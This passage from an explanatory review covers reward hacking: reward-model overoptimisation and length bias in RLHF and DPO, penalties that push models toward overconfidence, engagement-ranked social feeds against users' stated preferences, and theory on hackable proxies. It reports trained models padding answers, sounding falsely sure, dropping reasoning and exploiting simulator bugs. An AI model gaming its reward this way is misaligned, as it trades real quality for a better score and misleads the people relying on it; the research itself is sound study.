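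The peak also appears without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a language model learns directly from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, and found that it described well the rise and fall in answer quality, as judged by the language model GPT-4.

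But a developer may stop optimizing long before quality peaks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested an online form of DPO, which trains on newly written answers, with five strengths of the penalty for drifting. Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale, which rates competitors by their wins against each other. Gold ratings rose with proxy ratings over the tested range, so a strong penalty would have reduced quality.

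### How much of the gain was length

Many of the answers that score higher are longer. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen signs of this. When people edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Length differences explained about a third of the gap between their largest model and its imitation-trained counterpart.

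In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer on all three collections of preference data they tested: answers to general questions, answers to technical questions, and conversations. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers whose lengths differed by at most 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each group, where any gain could not come from much longer answers.

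| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same, with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On general questions, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. For the two question-answering collections, the last row is the safer estimate, because normal training changed answer lengths so much that few answers from before and after were comparable. The results in that row are similar.

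Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, with the highest reward at a target length. On the three collections, twelve simulated judges built on OpenAI's models preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. When training used the learned reward models, the judges preferred the resulting answers 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

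This could mean that the learned reward models had captured little besides length, or that the simulated judges also liked long answers. But the judges' taste for length is an incomplete explanation. On general questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained model won only 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty blocks repetitive filler, so the model has to lengthen its answers with real description.

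They also tried to remove the bias. Balancing the comparisons so that people's preferred answers were not longer on average cut the correlation between length and score on general questions from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding artificial comparisons to the training data worked better. It halved the correlation to 0.35 and kept accuracy at 62.5%.

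Changes to the reinforcement learning itself shortened the answers, though never to their original length. On general questions, rescaling the rewards cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated judges liked the answers about as much as before. A direct penalty on length stopped the model from learning on both question-answering collections. On conversations, the penalty cut answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred the shorter answers to the unpenalised ones only 44% of the time.

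### Length in the reward models of 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models depend less on length. *PIKA* (2025), a project that builds training data from model-written answers, had a reward model choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, and the reward model chose the longest answer for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

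Some reward models now have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a short correct answer, both around 180 words, and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank each correct answer above the wrong one equally often.

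An older reward model could not distinguish the short correct answer from the wrong one, but it usually scored the padded correct answer higher than the wrong one, apparently because of its length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often scored the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can overcorrect.

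Their own fix changes the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. They averaged the activations over padded correct answers and over short correct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents padding. They then removed the component along that direction from each activation before the model computed the score. This narrowed the gap between short and padded answers in both the old and new models, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark.

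Language models that act as judges vary in the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, preferred concise ones. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Preferring longer answers is therefore partly sensible, which makes the preference hard to remove cleanly. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a worse case from earlier work, in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

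### Penalties that move the problem or overshoot

The simplest fix for overlong answers is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each token. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this on a 3-billion-parameter chat model with a current reward model and three penalty strengths, one of them zero, training four models at each strength. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Their multiple-choice scores did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

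Tests by Fein and colleagues suggest why confidence replaced length. All five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included a phrase of doubt. A model that can no longer earn reward by writing more can still earn it by sounding sure, and leaving out doubts also shortens the answer.

Developers usually check a repair by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot tell a successful repair from one that shifts the problem to another flaw or lowers quality. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the trained model then writes different answers. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed was reported with the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone. They recommend examining the answers a model produces after optimisation,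 and tracking length, confidence and flattery along with correctness.

A penalty can also remove text that the model needs. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that predicts what a shopper will search for next from recent clicks and purchases. The model writes its reasoning and then a search query. The quality score combines how well the query matches the shopper's actual query, how well the shopper's behaviour supports it, and another language model's verdict. The developers trained six versions from the same starting point. They rewarded one for quality alone and also discouraged long reasoning in the other five, each in a different way.

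| Reward | Quality | Serious failures | Outputs with written reasoning | Median reasoning length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Quality minus a charge for length | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Charge only for good answers over a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| The same, with a budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
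| The same, with an adjustable charge | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Quality multiplied by a length discount | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

With the plain penalty on reasoning, quality reached 72.8% partway through training, with a median of only 6 reasoning tokens. Then the reasoning almost disappeared and quality fell below its starting level. The queries had become more fluent, with the expression score rising from 0.71 to 0.81, but the score for how well they followed from the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.63 to 0.39.

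With a plain per-token penalty, a shorter answer can earn more than a better one. Suppose the reward is quality minus 0.006 per reasoning token. A good answer with quality 0.8 and 60 reasoning tokens earns 0.44, while a guess with quality 0.5 and no reasoning earns 0.5. As with the early exit, the agent avoids the penalty by giving up on the reasoning.

The repaired versions compare length only among answers to the same input that have already passed a quality threshold. The budget for an input comes from the shorter of these acceptable answers, so a hard input gets a larger one. Being shorter than the budget earns nothing extra. In the last version, the reward for an acceptable answer is

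quality × exp(−λ × excess),

where the excess is the share by which the reasoning exceeds the budget and λ sets the strength of the discount. With a budget of 40 tokens and λ = 0.3, the 60-token answer has an excess of 0.5 and earns 0.69, so it still beats the guess. A further check weakens the discount if it would reverse a clear difference in quality.

The same kind of evaluation produced both the quality scores and the reward, so the final 78.6% may overstate the repaired system's quality. The collapse under the plain penalty is more convincing, because that model got worse on the score it was trained to raise.

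### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse writer

A more accurate reward model does not always help. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained many reward models to judge whether long answers to factual questions were relevant, factual and complete. They stopped training at different points so that the models' accuracy varied, from 49% to 69% on relevance, for example. They then used each one to train small language models and scored the results with separate, more accurate reward models.

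Moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models on all three criteria and at all three model sizes. For relevance and factuality, they also gave higher rewards than the most accurate reward models did. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted, and that the moderately accurate ones gave a more useful learning signal.

The evidence covers only one dataset, one reward model design, and language models that were already small in 2024. The separate judges were right only 70% to 78% of the time, so some of the apparent differences may come from their errors.

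Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the more expected pattern: larger reward models trained on more data led to better answers. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation. The two results can be reconciled, because accuracy on existing answers usually helps but does not measure how a reward model scores the unusual answers that training later produces. A developer choosing between two reward models can optimise a few answers against each and have people compare the results.

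## Recommender systems that maximise time spent

The reward models behind chat assistants learn from people's deliberate choices, while social media feeds and video apps learn mostly from what people do as they scroll, such as clicking, watching and replying. Designers reward the recommender for these actions item by item. These products have billions of users, and researchers have asked some of them whether they wanted what the feed showed them.

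### How a feed turns behaviour into a score

Keeping people entertained is too broad a goal for a platform to use when choosing which post to show next, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out. Platforms therefore predict engagement, meaning any action a user takes on an item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, drawing on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely a user is to click, like or reply to a post, and how long they will watch. The ranker multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total. Platforms often add hundreds of further terms, including scores for quality.

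The ranker scores each post separately, so this is not reinforcement learning. Engineers do use totals when they adjust the weights. They try a change on a random group of users for a week or two, in an A/B test, and compare measures such as clicks and posts seen. A change that keeps people scrolling raises those totals, so it is more likely to be released to everyone.

Some platforms use reinforcement learning to optimise the total directly. In the short-video system described in *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022), each recommended video is a step. Its reward is a weighted sum of play time, the share of the video played, and actions such as liking and commenting. The developers set the weights by studying how each behaviour related to the time users later spent in the app.

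Suppose one policy finds 8 videos that a user watches for 40 seconds each before leaving satisfied. Another keeps the user flicking through 30 videos for 15 seconds each. If the reward is seconds of watch time, the first session earns 320 and the second 450. A ranker that scores each video separately favours the first set, while a policy trained on the session total favours the second. Neither accounts for how satisfied the user was.

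Researchers often describe total engagement as satisfaction. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) bases its claim about satisfaction on interaction length and cumulative reward, which is that length times the average reward. *RecoMind* (2025) compares a reinforcement-learning policy with one that picks the best next item. With the reinforcement-learning policy, users watched 8.85% more videos, and the number of watches lasting at least 10 seconds rose by 15.81%. The paper describes this as a gain in engagement and satisfaction, but both figures measure only viewing behaviour.

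### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the behaviour of Twitter (now X) users with their opinions. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first 10 tweets the ranked feed would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the 10 most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then judged both sets of tweets in random order, saying for each tweet whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

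The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers vary.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but among political tweets they preferred the ones from the chronological feed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. The effects on preference and use have no common scale, but a ranker that increases viewing so much and stated preference so little is probably showing users many posts they would not choose.

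The study covers one point in time and only the top of each feed, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

### Why angry replies count for so much

The gap between engagement and preference depends on the kind of engagement. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 X users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. They then measured how closely the ranking of values in the feeds matched the users' own stated ranking, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

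Posts from accounts that users followed agreed moderately with the users' own values (0.30). For the values that the ranked feed promoted among those posts, the agreement was −0.15, so the ranking tended to favour values that users cared about less. The table breaks this down by party and shows the same measure for users' own actions.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
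| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the ranked feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but they also replied to content that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, yet X's ranker gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. For example, with weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply would score 0.20 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.254. A provocative post with a 3% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply would score 0.03 + 27 × 0.015 = 0.435 and appear higher in the feed.

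Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which users argue with a post and the ranker shows them more like it. They have not tested the loop directly, and their records of users' own actions come from only 149 people. In a second study, the result for Democrats was again negative, but the result for Republicans was slightly positive.

X appears to have found the same fault. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of the content that angered them. He said that in July X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had greatly reduced such content. The study's data therefore come from an older version of the ranker.

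### The case for engagement

Engagement, such as liking or reposting on X or coming back to a platform, does carry information about what people want. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, meaning that users keep choosing to use the platform. Retention is some evidence of what people want, because someone who returns after a week has had time to think about the choice.

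Survey answers are also an imperfect guide. Cunningham and colleagues report that answers change with the wording of the question, and that few people give a rating below 4 on a five-point scale. One platform's predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers.

Stated preferences can also be partisan. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed made of the 10 tweets, out of about 20, that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility between the parties than the ranked feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed had much less hostility without adding more content from the reader's own side.

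People also disagree about which feed they want. In a YouGov poll (*Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*), Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. They may use social media heavily because algorithmic ranking suits them, or they may have grown used to the ranking.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD but had no significant effect on well-being. The well-being result is weak evidence that the extra use was harmless or worthless, because Cunningham and colleagues find that changes in ranking rarely move such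 broad measures by more than 0.05 SD.

The ranked feed did change its users in other ways, which time spent does not measure. They moved towards conservative positions on current political issues by 0.12 SD and were more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching users off the ranked feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people continuing to follow accounts they found through the algorithm.

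### Adding users' answers to the reward

Platforms can ask users about individual videos and train the ranker on the answers. The Chinese video app Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" below the player. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those produce a click. This gives less than one answer per 10,000 views, so few that behavioural data would outweigh them in ordinary training. The researchers gave the answers a separate set of parameters in the model, and A/B tests showed higher satisfaction.

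Users engaged more than their own average with videos they called satisfying, and less with videos they called unsatisfying. This supports using engagement as a measure of satisfaction, but Kuaishou asked users only after they had watched 7 seconds or half the video, so it didn't collect opinions from people who skipped a video immediately.

Meta asked Facebook users how well a video matched their interests and compared the answers with its existing rules for inferring interest. When the rules identified a video as a true interest, users agreed only 48.3% of the time, according to *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). A small model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. Its inputs included the main ranker's predictions, so the behavioural data may already have contained much of the information needed to infer interest, with the old rules combining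 it badly.

Meta then used the new model to move videos up or down in the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Stated interest and engagement can therefore improve together, at least when the ranker initially gives too little weight to one of them. The test ratings probably came from the same kind of question used to train the model, so they are a less independent check.

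### Rewarding people for coming back

Many platforms now aim for retention instead of session length. A long session then adds no reward unless it brings the user back, and some tests show that session length and retention can conflict. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking for some users, whose activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. In both cases, optimising for a few weeks of engagement would have led to the wrong choice, even by the platform's own measure.

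Retention is hard to optimise directly because people return late, infrequently and for many reasons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, an app for saving and sharing images, finds behaviours within a session that predict a later return and rewards them. Tests showed gains in engagement and retention. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify combines the chance that a user will try a recommended item, such as a podcast, with a forecast of the listening habit that will follow. Both methods replace one proxy with another that is closer to the goal, but the new proxy's link to retention may weaken once a ranker optimises it.

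*SaFRO* (2026), a system for short-video search, also rewards signs that the user will come back, but the reward is zero if the user has to reword the query. The second search therefore counts as a failure of the first, whereas it would add to an engagement count.

Even a good predictor of whether users come back may not measure what they value. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a large video feed run by Meta, each with 58,000 to 77,000 answers. They asked users whether a video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more like it. They then added each answer to a model that predicted from past behaviour whether the user would come back the next day.

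| Information in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour only | 78.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning improved the prediction. Knowing whether people found a video worth their time added nothing, so training a ranker to bring people back does not particularly favour videos they find worthwhile. The answers to the two questions still had a correlation of 0.63 when averaged by user and type of content, so the targets overlap in practice.

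In a 14-day test, using the predicted answers in ranking raised sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced reports of bad content by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value to users. Retention also keeps part of the original problem over a longer period, because a person who learns what they needed and closes the app for good counts as a loss.

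### Feeds ranked for other goals

Two experiments around the 2024 US election replaced the feed's ranking objective and then asked people about the result. In one, described in Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady's team assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was chronological, and the third gave less weight to extremely active users and toxic posts.

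The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. It did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, which is the behaviour it was meant to increase. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

The other experiment had less encouraging results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 participants to the normal ranking or one of the alternatives, which promoted, for example, posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, or news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between the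 parties. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

Participants with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being did not change. Time spent can therefore rise under a ranker that is not optimised for it, and an objective that benefits society may not improve the user's experience. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants probably still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

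### What these rankers can show about reinforcement learning

The audits and the experiments on X and Bluesky mostly concern rankers that score posts one at a time, but their evidence about the reward also applies to reinforcement-learning agents. If people reply to posts they would rather not see, an agent rewarded for replies is also rewarded for showing those posts, and a stronger optimiser would probably exploit this error more.

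There is much less evidence on the effect of adding up rewards over a session. Milli and colleagues looked at 10 tweets per feed, so their study cannot show whether a policy would lengthen a visit from ten minutes to thirty. *RecoMind* reported longer viewing under reinforcement learning but did not measure whether users were glad of it. The clearest case of a recommender that padded its output is still the one Hou and colleagues trained, and its users were simulated.

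Reinforcement learning could also reduce the harm, because it can account for an item's later effects. A ranker that scores each post separately counts the watch time of a trashy video but not the later visits lost because of it. A policy trained over months could learn to avoid that video, as YouTube's engineers did by hand, provided that its reward includes later visits and that training can link those visits to the videos that affected them.

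## When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

A survival bonus, points for hitting targets and a judge's score for each step usually accompany good results, but agents trained on them stood still, drove in circles and padded their work, respectively. Designers need to know how wrong a proxy can be before optimising it does harm.

### How a small error per step adds up

Suppose that the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most e at every step, in either direction. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted errors add up to at most

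e + gamma × e + gamma² × e + … = e / (1 − gamma).

The proxy return of any policy is therefore within e / (1 − gamma) of its true return. Now compare the policy with the highest proxy return with the policy that is truly best. The proxy can overvalue the first by at most e / (1 − gamma) and undervalue the second by the same amount. Since the first scores at least as high under the proxy, its true return can fall short of the best by at most

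2e / (1 − gamma).

With an error of e = 0.01, the agent can lose up to 0.2 at gamma 0.9, 2 at gamma 0.99 and 20 at gamma 0.999. The loss can reach these limits. Suppose an agent chooses between two behaviours that continue forever, one truly worth 0.01 per step and the other −0.01, and the proxy gives 0 for both. If the agent picks the worse one, it loses 0.02 on every step, which adds up to 2 at gamma 0.99.

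Whether such a loss matters depends on the task. If every step can earn a true reward of up to 1, as in balancing a pole, the highest possible return also grows with the horizon, from 10 at gamma 0.9 to 100 at gamma 0.99, so the bound is 2% of the maximum in both cases. But a finished report earns its 1 only once. The bound of 0.2 at gamma 0.9 is a fifth of that value, and the bound of 2 at gamma 0.99 exceeds it, so it no longer guarantees that the agent will hand in anything. Long horizons magnify small step errors because the error recurs at every step, while the agent reaches the goal once. An error of 0.01 per step in favour of continuing adds up to 0.1 over an endless trajectory at gamma 0.9, but to 1 at gamma 0.99, as much as the reward for handing in.

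Without discounting, the bound is 2e times the largest number of steps. For a 40-step limit and e = 0.01, that is 0.8.

The bound is hard to use with a learned reward, because e is the largest error anywhere, not the average, and unusual answers, such as the over-optimised summaries, can score far too high. The bound can also be much too pessimistic, because a proxy only needs to put policies in the right order. In the row of four states, the added potentials changed the reward for a single move by as much as 9 but left the best policy unchanged, because the changes cancelled over the trajectory.

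### Why almost every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, and as unhackable if no such change exists. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same expected return when one is better under the true reward.

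"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot cleans each room with certainty or not at all, because a higher score under this proxy then never means fewer clean rooms.

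The proxy is no longer safe to optimise once the robot can act partly at random. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. The worse policy therefore has the higher proxy return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose any stochastic policy, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

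The proof is short if the agent may choose between policies at random at the start and remember the choice. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and not constant. The two rewards then share a best policy and a worst policy, and we can rescale both returns so that the worst scores 0 and the best scores 1. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.4, and otherwise the worst, scores 0.4 on both scales. Now take any policy that scores 0.3 on the true reward and 0.5 on the proxy. Switching to it from the random mixture raises the proxy return from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 0.4 to 0.3, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. The same argument works for any policy whose two scores differ. Every policy must therefore score the same on both scales, so the two rewards rank policies identically.

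Policies that look only at the current state need a different argument. The expected return of such a policy is linear in the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Small changes to the policy can shift these counts in any direction the environment permits, and two linear functions can rank all the resulting points in the same order only if they increase in the same direction.

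The result still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the best return, or only policies that act almost deterministically. It doesn't hold for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

A reward that increases with the number of steps gives a simple example of a wrongly ranked pair. Suppose an agent submits an acceptable report with probability p at each step, so it takes 1/p steps on average. The proxy gives 1 for the report and 0.05 for every step, without discounting. The reader values the report at 1 but loses 0.01 for every step spent waiting.

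| Probability of handing in at each step | Average steps | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

Any two rows form such a pair. Even the smallest reduction in p raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the agent doesn't have to find a clever exploit.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict because it counts every reversal, including those that training would never find. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because some policy could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. The definition also ignores how much true return the agent would lose. A hackable proxy is therefore not guaranteed to be safe to optimise, but experiments are needed to measure how often optimising it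 causes harm. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

### Why quality can rise before it falls

Optimising a flawed proxy often helps at first. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the linear view of return to explain why the true reward rises and then falls as an agent optimises the proxy.

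Suppose an agent has ten steps and spends each one editing, checking or idling. An edit is truly worth 2 and a check 1, but the proxy gives 1 for an edit and 2 for a check. Idling is worth 0 under both the true reward and the proxy. At first, the agent edits for 2 steps, checks for 2 and idles for 6.

| Stage of training | Edits | Checks | Idle steps | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
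| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No idle steps left | 2 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| End | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first, replacing idle steps with checks is the fastest way to raise the proxy return, and it also raises the true return. Once the idle steps run out, only replacing edits with checks raises the proxy return further. Each edit replaced adds 1 to the proxy return and subtracts 1 from the true return.

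All the ways of dividing ten steps among three activities form a triangle, with a corner for each policy that does only one thing. In general, the counts that policies can achieve form a polytope, a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward function points in some direction through this solid, and training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between two rewards by the angle between their directions, ignoring any part of a reward that no policy can affect. In the example, the angle is 60 degrees.

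If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true return rises at first. When the path reaches a wall, it turns to follow the direction along the wall that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true return. The same can happen each time the path turns at another wall. A fall in true return is less likely when the angle is smaller and more likely with more optimisation.

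The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer first chooses θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. During training, the designer tracks how much proxy return the policy gains per unit of distance it moves through the solid. This gain is largest on the free stretch and shrinks at every wall. Training stops when the gain falls below sin θ times its largest possible value. In the example, θ is 60°, so the threshold is 0.87 of the maximum. The gain along the wall is only half the maximum, so training stops at a true return of 12. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20° would use a threshold of 0.34 and keep training until the true return fell to 10.

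Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, a walk along a cliff and randomly generated tasks. They built proxies by blending the true reward with a second random one in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments the true return rose and then dropped. The stopping rule prevented the drop every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it protects against the worst true reward within the chosen angle. If the true reward in the example had been the proxy itself, stopping early would have left the agent with 18 instead of 20.

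The 19.3% comes from random blends of rewards, so it does not estimate how often a carefully designed proxy fails in practice. The rule is also hard to apply to large tasks, where estimating the counts takes a lot of computation. The researchers who trained the trailer-editing agents applied a rougher version of the same idea by fading out the step scores at about the point where the outcome scores had begun to fall in an earlier run. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle directly where an expensive but trustworthy measure exists, such as expert judgement.

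### When a stronger agent finds the flaw

The geometric account predicts that more optimisation makes harm more likely. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by keeping a flawed reward fixed and making the agent more capable. They used four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*.

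The nine proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for harsh acceleration. Others used a different measure, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. One measured the right thing over too small an area, counting speeds only near the point where cars merge.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tests nine proxy rewards on agents of different capability. It varies capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, but also by changing the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability rose. In four of those five, the fall was sudden, and the agent's behaviour changed at a particular network size.

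The clearest example is a self-driving car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged, which scored higher. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp all travel at 25 metres per second after the merge, the average speed is 25. If the car on the ramp stops and the others travel at 28, the average rises to 26.7. But the average travel time over a kilometre also rises, from 40 seconds to 63, if the stopped car is counted as a 600-second wait.

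The COVID policies changed in a similar way. The proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, before hospitals showed strain, which kept both infections and average restrictions low but would have been unpopular. A critic could argue that the larger network found the better policy and the designer's "true" reward is the doubtful one. In the insulin task, the proxy measured medical risk while the true reward measured the cost to a patient with little money. The larger network reduced the risk, but the extra insulin it used cost more than the hospital visits it avoided.

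*Riverraid* shows that greater capability can also be harmless. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents, much like the standing humanoid, collected the survival reward without moving, by using a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued.

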